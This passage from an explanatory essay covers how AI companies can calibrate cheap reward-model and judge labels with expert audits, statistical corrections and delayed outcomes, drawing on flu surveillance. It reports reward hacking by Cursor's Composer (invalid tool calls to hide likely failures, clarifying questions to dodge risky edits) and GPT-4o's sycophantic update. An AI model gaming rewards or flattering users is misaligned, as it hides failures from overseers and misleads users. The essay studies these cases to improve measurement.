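The ratio may not measure inconsistency well, either. Li and colleagues wanted to cover the whole scale, so the prompts on a single theme range from mild to appalling. A careful rater who gives 10 to a mild question about self-harm and 90 to a dangerous one will have widely scattered scores within the theme. A rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm will look consistent and will also have a high average, which could account for some of the 13-point gap.

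The repeated and reworded items are better evidence, and they show that some labels don't express a stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues think raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. They consider it an open question whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

They discuss the objection that a good enough statistical model could treat all of this as noise, and they accept it for some constructed preferences. If a rater picks answer A in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and training on it is defensible. But with a non-attitude, there is no preference for the model to recover. A reward model also shouldn't learn preferences that depend on a prompt's wording or on which answer came first.

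### Raters who disagree for good reasons

A rater can also be consistent and still answer a different question from her colleagues. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Asking each rater twice won't reveal this, because each will give the same answer both times. The company has to interview them, or test whether groups of raters respond differently to the same items.

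Sometimes several answers are acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia dates from 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. An answer that explained both dates would probably satisfy everybody. But a rater who has to choose between an answer that says 1957 and one that says 1963 can't ask for that explanation, and the reward model learns to score one date above the other.

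In one study, 20 Malaysian participants judged AI answers to 107 prompts about local issues. Each prompt had three answers and three raters, who could accept any number of answers. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three raters accepted more than one answer, so picking a single winner would have discarded an answer that most raters found acceptable.

The 79% reflects how readily participants accepted answers more than it reflects Malaysian culture. Chua and colleagues report that participants accepted 65% of the answers they judged. If they had accepted 65% at random, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The reasons participants wrote down are better evidence, since some of them defended the losing answers from a coherent local or cultural point of view.

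Experts also disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on safety tests of mental health AI, attributes their disagreement to the frameworks and norms they work with rather than to demographic differences.

If a company kept only the answers on which raters agree, it would have a decent reference standard for easy cases, but a method that works on those may fail on the rest. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. An AI judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.93 on those items and about 0.76 on the ones where people were most divided. ILINet, by contrast, covered the H1N1 outbreak in the spring of 2009 as well as ordinary winters, so it could be used to check a method under both conditions.

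### ILINet isn't a true count either

An epidemiologist could reply that flu surveillance has no right answer either, since ILINet misses people who stay home and counts people with other illnesses. Starting with the 2021–22 season, CDC even broadened its definition of flu-like illness to include patients whose symptoms have a known cause other than flu.

Holidays distort the percentage too. In the week of Thanksgiving 2025, CDC recorded 70,418 visits for influenza-like illness, up from 66,225 the week before, while total visits fell from 2.66 million to 2.30 million. The percentage rose from 2.5% to 3.0%. With the previous week's total it would have been about 2.6%, so most of the rise came from people not going to the doctor for other things. A nowcast fitted to ILINet has to reproduce that rise whether or not more people were ill. If epidemiologists can recalibrate against a number like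 this, it seems unfair to require knowing the true quality of answers before recalibrating a reward model.

This objection is largely right. Recalibration requires a convention that people agree on, that stays the same from week to week, and that doesn't depend on the proxy. It doesn't require a true count. CDC describes its surveillance case definitions in much the same way, as uniform criteria for counting cases consistently in different places, not for diagnosing patients. People could see that Google's flu estimates in early 2013 were far too high without knowing how many Americans had flu. Even the certified weight used to check a kitchen scale rests on a convention. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined by international agreement as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris.

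Relying on a convention means accepting its faults, though. A nowcast corrected against ILINet reproduces ILINet's errors, including the Thanksgiving jump. Epidemiologists can tolerate this partly because they can compare ILINet with other measurements. CDC draws on nine sources of flu data, including laboratory tests and hospital admissions with confirmed flu. If visits for fevers and coughs rise while the share of positive flu tests stays flat, something other than flu is probably going around. AI companies have comparable checks for factual accuracy, but it is hard to think of one for tone.

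Changing a convention also means that new data can't be compared directly with earlier data. CDC changed its definition openly in 2021, and for every clinic at once, but raters who gradually come to expect longer answers change what "good" means without telling anyone, and perhaps without noticing.

### A written specification and a fixed panel

AI companies could adopt a convention of their own. OpenAI, for example, publishes the Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. A fixed panel could take a random sample of answers every week and decide which of them complied with it. The percentage that complied would be a rough counterpart to ILINet's, and the company could recalibrate its cheaper labels against it.

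Agreement would be easy to get within one company but harder across the industry. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that no single objective number captures the value of generated text, and that reward models depend on the policies of the organization that builds them. A compliance rate would have the same limitation. OpenAI could use it to check whether its own labels were drifting, but it wouldn't show whether OpenAI's answers were better than a competitor's.

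The panel would also have to apply the document consistently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three AI judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, assess 5,000 answers from OpenAI models against the whole Model Spec. Claude found a problem or an ambiguity in 48% of the answers, Gemini in 37% and o3 in 36%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers.

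Some of that agreement is luck, since two judges who flag answers at random will often coincide. Researchers allow for this with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A version of kappa for three judges was 0.42 in this experiment. The human raters in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* averaged 0.33, though on a different task.

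Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers belong in one category. Suppose two raters each approve 95 answers out of 100 and agree on 92. They would agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. *SpecEval* (2025) reported low kappas when three people checked 60 answers against individual statements from the Model Spec, because most of the answers complied. AI judges agreed with each person about as well as the other people did, or better, so replacing a human panel with models wouldn't necessarily make the ratings less consistent.

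Zhang and colleagues wrote their prompts to force a choice between two values, so the judges would probably agree more often on everyday questions. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude objected that leaving out well-established theories was itself inaccurate. On a question about how banks assess loans, Claude accepted the answer and o3 objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Neither judge is stricter in every case, so subtracting a fixed amount from Claude's count wouldn't make their judgments match. OpenAI could settle such cases one by one by adding rulings to the Model Spec, much as CDC settles what counts as a fever by giving a temperature.

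*Reliability* means giving the same verdict each time, and *validity* means measuring the right thing. A kitchen scale that always shows 520 grams for a 500-gram weight is reliable but not valid.

AI judges can be unreliable even when the task stays the same. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI systems that check code, a model judged 11 items again with identical text and evidence and repeated its earlier verdict on only 7. Eleven items is a very small sample, and a company can reduce this kind of noise by asking several times and taking the majority verdict. Elsewhere in the study, two AI judges agreed on 84 of 91 items (kappa 0.85), which the study notes "is agreement and not accuracy". One judge was the agent that had run the study, and the other was the model that had reviewed it.

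Validity is harder to obtain, because repeating the question doesn't help if every judge makes the same mistake, so the panel's independence matters. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, o3 was both a judge and one of the five models whose answers were judged. A panel of models whose training rewarded long answers may well rate long answers highly every week.

A panel can also apply a document correctly and still miss much of what makes an answer good. When a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build weapons for self-defense, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun out of household items. Some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others only refused. The judges passed all of them. A compliance rate can therefore show that a policy is getting worse at following the rules, but it often can't show which of two acceptable answers a reward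 model should prefer.

How to test the panel's validity depends on the raters' role. If they extend the designers' judgment, the designers can grade some of the same answers and compare. If they judge facts, someone can look the facts up. If the company wants to know what a population thinks, it needs a survey, because a panel applying the company's own specification doesn't measure that, however reliable the panel is.

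Authority is the odd case because there is no reference standard for a vote, but there is one for applying a written rule. Coyne describes a variant of AI training called Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside group chooses the principles and a model applies them. If the group decided that a chatbot should stay neutral on abortion, nobody could show that the decision was wrong, but the group's members could read 50 of the model's verdicts and count how many misapplied the rule.

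## Expert audits in place of official counts

A company that has no official count can produce a small one of its own through an *expert audit*. It pays experts to carefully grade a random sample of answers, then compares their grades with the cheap labels on the same answers. The comparison shows how often the cheap labels are wrong, and the company uses those error rates to correct its figures for the answers the experts didn't grade.

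The answers that experts grade have to represent the whole set. If experts grade only answers that look doubtful, the resulting error rates apply only to doubtful answers. How the grades are divided among groups of answers also affects the accuracy of the estimate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, grouped by how confident the model said it was. When an audit of 200 answers took equal numbers from each confidence group, its estimate of overall accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points, because many of the grades went to groups that contained few answers. Sampling each group in proportion to its size cut the error to 2.5 points. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, slightly more than with proportional sampling but much less than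 with equal numbers from each group.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The standard way to correct the cheap labels comes from epidemiology. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen worked out how to use a screening test that makes mistakes to estimate the share of a population that has a disease. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives the derivation, which needs only the test's *sensitivity* and *specificity*. For a rater of AI answers, sensitivity is the share of good answers the rater approves, and specificity is the share of bad answers the rater rejects.

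Let $\theta$ be the true share of good answers. The answers a rater approves are a mixture of good ones, approved correctly, and bad ones, approved by mistake:

$$\text{approval rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

Collecting the terms that contain $\theta$ gives

$$\text{approval rate} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \theta + 1 - \text{specificity}$$

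and solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{approval rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a rater approves 700 out of 1,000 answers, and an audit finds that the rater's sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7. The true share of good answers is then (0.70 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. This matches the 700 approvals, since the rater approves about 600 of the 667 good answers and about 100 of the 333 bad ones.

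The raw approval rate was only three points too high here because the 67 good answers the rater rejected partly offset the 100 bad ones the rater approved. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to AI judges and use the same two error rates as their running example. With those rates, raw approval is correct when 75% of answers are good, too low above that and too high below it. A policy with 20% good answers would have an approval rate of 42%. Improvements also look smaller than they are, because approval rises by only six points when the share of good answers rises by ten.

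The denominator, called Youden's J, measures how well the rater tells good answers from bad. A rater who approves 70% of good answers and 70% of bad ones has a J of zero, and the formula fails because the approval rate would be 70% however many of the policy's answers were good. A J slightly above zero is nearly as bad, because at 0.1 an error of one percentage point in the approval rate becomes an error of ten points in the result.

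### What 200 expert grades buy

The audit only estimates the rater's error rates, so uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected figure. If experts are going to grade 200 randomly chosen answers anyway, the company could ignore the cheap rater and report the share of those answers that the experts approved. The correction is worthwhile only if it gives a more accurate estimate than that share.

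With the error rates above, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than the experts' own average. By the variance formulas that Lee and colleagues use, the experts' average has a 95% margin of error of about ±6.5 points, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a margin of about ±8.3, even if an AI judge has rated an unlimited number of other answers. The correction uses the experts' grades only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the experts' approval rate of about two thirds on a random sample, which is already a decent estimate of the share of all answers they would approve.

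*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) does use it. The method starts with the judge's approval rate on all the answers and subtracts the amount by which the judge was too generous in the audit:

$$\hat\theta = \text{judge's rate on all answers} - (\text{judge's rate in audit} - \text{experts' rate in audit})$$

Suppose the judge approved 70% of all answers, and in an audit of 200 answers it approved 142 (71%) while the experts approved 135 (67.5%). The estimate is then 70% − (71% − 67.5%) = 66.5%. If the audit sample happens to contain too many good answers, both audit rates rise, so much of the sampling error cancels out. A refined version, PPI++, weights the judge's contribution and shrinks that weight toward zero when the judge is poor, which moves the estimate toward the experts' average.

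Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. Their formulas give these margins for the running example:

| Method, with 200 expert grades | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Experts' average, no judge | ±6.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.3 |
| PPI | ±5.6 |
| PPI++ | ±5.1 |

A mediocre judge therefore helps modestly. Without one, the company would need about 320 expert grades instead of 200 to narrow the uncertainty from ±6.5 to ±5.1.

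More accurate judges help more. For Rogan–Gladen to beat the experts' average, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85%, even in the most favorable case, when half the answers are good. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough, so whether the method helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

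Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to exam questions, which gave 56 pairings. The Rogan–Gladen correction would have reduced the number of expert grades needed in only six of them, and in none when the questions included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it with this correction would have required four times as many expert grades as using no judge. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have been right about 81% of the time. PPI would do better than Rogan–Gladen.

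### Using an old audit on a new policy

Rogan–Gladen's one advantage over PPI is that it stays accurate when the company changes its policy and keeps the old audit, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't change. Suppose the new policy is worse and the judge's approval rate drops from 70% to 58%. Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 0.28 / 0.60, or about 47%. PPI would still subtract the old gap of about three points and report 55%, because it needs an audit of the policy it is estimating. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

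Epidemiologists make that assumption too. *From case counts to probability sampling* simulates a year of pandemic surveillance that tests randomly chosen people in addition to collecting the usual case counts, and it corrects the test results with the same formula. The correction is reliable only while the test's error rates are constant. That is reasonable to expect of a laboratory test, but an AI judge's error rates may depend on how confidently a policy writes.

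*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
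|---|---|---|
| Raw approval rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one audit for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, an audit for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, an audit for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing one audit made a wrong answer much worse, and the interval made it look certain. Separate audits removed the false certainty, but only PPI++ got the direction right, and even its interval missed the true lead of 4.8.

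Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model before relying on any correction, and checking whether the difference between the two values could be zero. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the judge's J was similar for both models. Gemma was ahead by 0.3 points in mathematics, but the shared audit put it behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded a tie. A company comparing this month's policy with last month's is usually also looking for a small difference between two similar models.

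### Testing whether a calibration still holds

Cursor can ship a new version of Composer every five hours, which leaves experts little time to review 200 answers. A quicker option is to keep the old calibration and test on a small sample whether it *transports*, meaning that it still holds for the new policy. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) built a method around such a test in *Causal Judge Evaluation*.

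Five policies each answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The base policy was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The second was the same model with a different random seed, the third was the same model with different standing instructions, and the fourth was the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The fifth gave deliberately confusing and unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, judged every answer and gave it a score.

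The "oracle", Landesberg and Narayan's term for the source of the correct scores, was GPT-5 rather than a human expert. The experiment shows how well a cheap model can stand in for one that costs about 16 times as much. Both models come from OpenAI and may score answers similarly, which could make the cheap model easier to calibrate against GPT-5 than against people. Landesberg and Narayan expect human raters or business results to replace GPT-5 in real use.

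The calibration step converts the judge's scores into GPT-5's. GPT-5 grades a sample of the base policy's answers, and isotonic regression then estimates the average GPT-5 score for each judge score, with the constraint that a higher judge score never converts to a lower result. Suppose the judge gave scores of 60, 70 and 80 to equal numbers of answers, and GPT-5's averages for those groups were 50, 46 and 65. The first two averages are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with 48 and leaves the third at 65. This keeps the overall average for the sample equal to GPT-5's. The version that ranked policies best also accounted for answer length, because AI judges often favor long answers regardless of quality.

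The method then converts the judge's scores for every policy's answers and averages the results. When GPT-5 graded 5% of the base policy's answers (about 250), the method's ordering of pairs of policies matched GPT-5's 99% of the time. This cost about $4, whereas having GPT-5 grade every answer would have cost $55.

That was the best case. Across all the sample sizes and audit shares tested, the figure was 94%, and the judge's raw scores reached 91% without calibration. Four of the ten pairs also include the unhelpful policy, which is easy to rank last. Calibration made a bigger difference to the scores themselves. For the four ordinary policies, it cut the typical error from about eight points to between two and three on a 100-point scale. The 95% intervals calculated from raw scores never contained the right value, while those from calibrated scores contained it about 95% of the time, once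 the calculation allowed for uncertainty in the calibration.

The transport test looks at *residuals*. An answer's residual is GPT-5's score minus the calibrated judge score. If the calibration holds for a policy, some residuals will be positive and some negative, but their mean should be zero:

$$\text{mean of } (\text{GPT-5's score} - \text{calibrated judge score}) = 0$$

Landesberg and Narayan ran this test separately for each of the four policies other than the base. They recommend 50 to 200 oracle grades per policy, though GPT-5 graded a quarter of the answers in the reported test. Three policies passed. The unhelpful one failed with a mean residual of −0.31, meaning the calibrated judge overrated its answers by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a policy fails, their rule is to recalibrate on its answers or refuse to report a score for it. They could still rank the unhelpful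 policy last, because it scored below the others even with its answers overrated.

If individual residuals typically scatter by 20 points, a handful of grades would be enough to detect a shift of 31 points. To detect a shift of 3 points four times out of five, the company would need about 350 grades, more than the test is supposed to require. Successive versions of a real product probably differ by amounts closer to 3 than to 31. In a more typical example from Landesberg and Narayan, GPT-4o mini judged its own computer code, with automatic tests as the reference, and overrated itself by an average of 6.5 points (a mean residual of −0.065). The mean residual can also be zero because errors cancel, such as when a judge overrates long answers and underrates short ones. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this and suggest running the test within subgroups or score ranges.

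They also compared their method with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Their method's typical error was 0.4 points, against about 6 for Rogan–Gladen, which loses information by reducing the judge's score to a yes or no. But when they changed the calibration sample so that the first answer in a pair won 30% or 70% of the time, rather than the true 51%, their method was off by 14 points and Rogan–Gladen by less than one.

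Moving a calibration to a different kind of task is harder still. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, had 13 AI judges estimate the probability that answers were correct in eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarizing. They fitted a calibration in one domain and applied it in another, for 1,176 combinations of judge, domains and answering model. In 34% of the main set of 448 combinations, reusing a calibration fitted with Platt scaling made the judge's probabilities less accurate than leaving them unadjusted. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, did harm only 9% of the time when they fitted it to 16 graded answers from the new domain.

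Part of that contrast comes from the choice of method. Platt scaling adjusts two numbers and temperature scaling adjusts only one, so Platt scaling can more easily overfit a small sample. Compared with using the old domain's labels, using 16 fresh grades lowered Platt scaling's rate of harm from 34% to 12%, but temperature scaling's only from 13% to 9%. Most of the judges were small models, and automatic rules rather than experts decided which answers were correct.

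Afrin and Shihab also looked for a way to predict which calibrations would fail. The most obvious warning sign, a large difference in accuracy between the two domains, was only weakly related to harm. The correlation was 0.25, which could easily be chance, and it was 0.09 for answers from a second model. They also tried a formal test for whether an old calibration had failed, but even with 1,024 graded answers it detected only 13% of the failures. A company with a few dozen expert grades does better to refit the calibration with them than to try to prove that the old one has failed. ARGO does something similar with ILINet, refitting every week without first checking whether anything has changed.

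### When the experts are wrong

So far the experts' verdicts have been treated as correct. Where experts disagree because they hold different views of good practice, as the mental health experts in the previous section did, there may be no error to correct. But experts make mistakes on questions of fact, and Choi and colleagues extend the correction to cover these mistakes.

Suppose the experts in the running example approve 95% of good answers and reject 95% of bad ones. The true share of good answers is still 67%, but the experts approve only 65%. Measured against their verdicts, the judge seems to have a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.64, instead of 0.9 and 0.7. Putting those values and the 70% approval rate into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 65%, which is the share of all the answers that the experts would approve, including their mistakes.

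Applying the formula a second time, with the experts' own error rates, gives (0.65 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.67. But someone has to check the experts to find those error rates, perhaps by having several of them discuss each disputed answer until they agree. Choi and colleagues point out that a single grade per answer isn't enough to work out the experts' reliability. The checking has to stop somewhere, and there the company relies on a convention, as epidemiologists do with ILINet.

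For a single policy, the second correction works even if the judge and the experts tend to make the same mistakes. To reuse the judge's error rates on another policy, the company would need to find the true rates, which requires assuming that the judge's mistakes are independent of the experts' mistakes among answers of the same true quality.

Suppose the judge approves 30 of 100 bad answers and the experts wrongly approve 20. If their mistakes are independent, the judge approves 6 of the experts' 20 and 24 of the 80 that the experts reject. Its measured specificity on those 80 is 70%, which matches its true specificity. If every answer that fools the experts also fools the judge, the judge approves only 10 of the 80, and its measured specificity is 87.5%. The judge looks much better than it is because the audit counts the mistakes it shares with the experts as correct approvals. Answers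 that are fluent, confident and wrong are the most likely to fool both. Choi and colleagues cover this case only in theory, since their experiments used exam questions with an answer key.

An audit by fallible experts can still expose large errors in the cheap labels, but it is less useful for small ones. If experts wrongly approve 5% of bad answers, a company can't rely on their audit to tell whether a new policy is one point better than the old one.

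### GPT-4o and the missing rule

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it soon rolled back. Before the release, experts' opinions had conflicted with user data, and OpenAI followed the user data. It later said that a new reward for thumbs-up clicks, along with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

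Before the launch, the new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new model with those of users on the old one. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal the company had just trained the model on. The A/B test could therefore show that people liked the new answers, but not whether they were right to like them.

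OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. Nobody specifically flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good numbers, and it chose to launch the update.

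The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call" in a longer account a few days later.

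These checks were not an expert audit in the sense used here, because the testers didn't grade a random sample and so had no error rate with which to correct the thumbs-up data. But a proper audit might not have changed the outcome either, because OpenAI had no rule for what to do when experts and users disagreed. Suppose the testers had reported that the share of good answers had fallen from 67% to 60%. Someone would still have had to decide whether that drop outweighed a successful A/B test, when the update was ready and users seemed happy.

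Flu researchers don't face that decision every week because they have already accepted that CDC's figure overrides Google's. Landesberg and Narayan's method also sets its rule in advance. If the transport test fails, no score is reported, however good it looks.

OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. This gives the experts' view more weight, but OpenAI hasn't said how much unease is enough to block a launch. An obvious objection to a strict rule is that a few employees could overrule millions of users on a matter of taste. The April episode also provides little evidence of how often such a rule would block a good update. The testers were right to be uneasy about this update, which is evidence of their sensitivity. Their specificity depends on how often they had felt the same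 about updates that turned out fine, which OpenAI didn't report.

A company could make the rule more precise by setting a threshold in advance. For example, it might decide not to launch an update if the share of good answers falls by five percentage points or more in a random audit, regardless of users' clicks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, experts would need to grade about 1,400 answers from each version, or fewer if both versions answered the same prompts.

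## Delayed outcomes in place of delayed counts

A company can pay experts to grade an AI's answer, or it can wait for a *delayed outcome*, an event after the interaction that bears on whether the answer was good. For example, a programmer might keep or delete the code the AI wrote, and a shopper might keep or return the television it recommended. A delayed outcome is much like ILINet's final figure because it arrives late and no rater produces it.

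Epidemiologists correct for late reports by estimating what share is still to come. This requires a measurable delay and that every case eventually appears in the data. AI products often meet the first requirement but rarely the second, because many people who get a bad answer never find out or never tell anyone.

### Scaling up a partial count

*Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version of the correction. The method arranges case reports in a table with a row for each date and a column for each length of delay. The older rows are complete, so they show what share of cases is normally reported after each delay. The latest rows have gaps, which the method fills by scaling up the reports so far, as CDC's nowcast of emergency department visits does. Johnson and colleagues measure how far off such estimates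 tend to be by repeating the calculation for past dates and comparing the results with the reports that came in later.

The same arithmetic works for a coding assistant. Suppose it makes 1,000 edits on Monday, and programmers later revert (undo) some of them. Records from past months show how long reverts take:

| Time since the edit | Share of eventual reverts that have happened |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% |
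| 1 week | 80% |
| 4 weeks | 100% |

By Tuesday, programmers have reverted 60 of Monday's edits. Without waiting four weeks, the company can expect 60 / 0.50 = 120 reverts in the end, or 12% of the edits.

The method assumes that delays stay the same. If a new version of the assistant makes mistakes that take longer to notice, perhaps only 30% of reverts will happen on the first day. With a true total of 120, the company would see 36 reverts by Tuesday and estimate 72. The other reverts arrive over the next four weeks, which corrects the estimate and lets the company update its delay table.

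Advertisers have a version of this problem for individual clicks. If someone clicks on an ad and hasn't bought anything by Tuesday, they may buy on Friday or never. An early model by Chapelle, which *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) describes, estimates the chance of a purchase and the delay together. With the simplest assumption about delays,

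$$P(\text{no purchase after } t \text{ days}) = (1 - p) + p\,e^{-t/d}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the click ever leads to a purchase and $d$ is the average delay, in days, when it does. The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers people who haven't bought yet. If $p$ is 20% and $d$ is two days, someone who hasn't bought after two days still has about an 8% chance of buying. After ten days the chance is about 0.2%, and the advertiser can safely count the click as a failure.

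These methods also tend to assume a stable delay, as *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) points out. A sale that ends on Sunday would presumably make people buy sooner, and a model fitted to ordinary weeks would count some of those early purchases as extra ones.

### Failures that never turn up

Delay correction estimates the final number of reports. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* defines its target as the total number of cases eventually reported. That is good enough for flu, where ILINet's final figure is the agreed reference. But a company with a coding assistant wants to know about bad edits, and some of those stay in the code unreported because nobody notices them.

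All of these are consistent with 120 eventual reverts:

| Bad edits | Share of bad edits that programmers ever revert | Eventual reverts |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100% | 120 |
| 240 | 50% | 120 |
| 480 | 25% | 120 |

Nothing in the timing of the reverts can tell the company which row it is in. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, faced the same problem with tuberculosis in Brazil. Brazilian law requires the reporting of every case, yet the World Health Organization estimated that the system had detected only 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in 2012, 2013 and 2014. In their model, the expected count is the true number of cases multiplied by the reporting rate:

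$$\text{expected count} = \text{reporting rate} \times \text{true number}$$

Many cases with poor reporting and few cases with good reporting fit the data equally well. To tell them apart, a researcher needs either some places where the count is known to be complete or outside knowledge of the reporting rate. Stoner and colleagues used outside knowledge because Brazil had no complete local counts.

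Extra data about each case may not help. Stoner and colleagues found that their model alone can't identify whether a variable affects the disease or the reporting. For example, if programmers revert more of an AI assistant's edits in projects with automatic tests, the assistant may be making more mistakes there, or the tests may be catching more of them.

A company can estimate the reporting rate, the share of bad edits that programmers revert, by having experts audit the edits that nobody reverted. Suppose experts check 200 of the 880 edits that programmers kept and find that 27 are bad. That suggests about 119 bad edits among the 880. If all 120 reverted edits were also bad, programmers reverted about half of the bad edits. With only 200 checks, the true share could be from about 43% to 61%. The outcome data save experts from checking the reverted edits, but experts still need to check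 a sample of the kept ones.

If the reporting rate were constant, reverts would at least show the correct trend, but a new model can change the rate. Suppose the next version makes 300 bad edits instead of 240, but its mistakes are subtler and programmers revert only 30% of them. Reverts fall from 120 to 90, so the assistant appears to have improved even though it made 25% more mistakes, and waiting another month won't change that.

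### Code that programmers keep

Coding is probably the best case for delayed outcomes. According to Jackson and colleagues, programmers usually react within an hour to an edit suggested by Composer, Cursor's coding model. In each training cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current version, converts them into rewards and updates the model. It then runs its standard tests to catch any obvious decline and releases the new version, as often as every five hours.

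Cursor tested the result by comparing versions on live users. With the improved version of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or say how long an edit had to survive to count, so it is hard to tell how much better the code was.

Still, whether an edit survives is better evidence than whether a programmer accepted it, because survival, unlike acceptance, counts against an edit that the programmer accepts and then deletes. Cursor trained its smaller Tab feature on acceptance, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers used the editor as much as before, they accepted about as many suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the gain was in fewer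 interruptions.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards, both by removing failures from the data. One involved tool calls, the instructions Composer issues to read files or run commands. Cursor had been discarding examples with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and those tasks never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

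The second case was harder to spot because asking a clarifying question is sometimes the right thing to do. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor noticed because it was tracking how often Composer made edits, and it changed the reward to stop that rate from falling. CDC compares flu visits with all other visits for a similar reason.

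Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get things done and will object. This seems right for failures that users notice, such as a pointless question. But a user who receives code with a hidden security hole has no reason to complain, so the edit counts as having survived.

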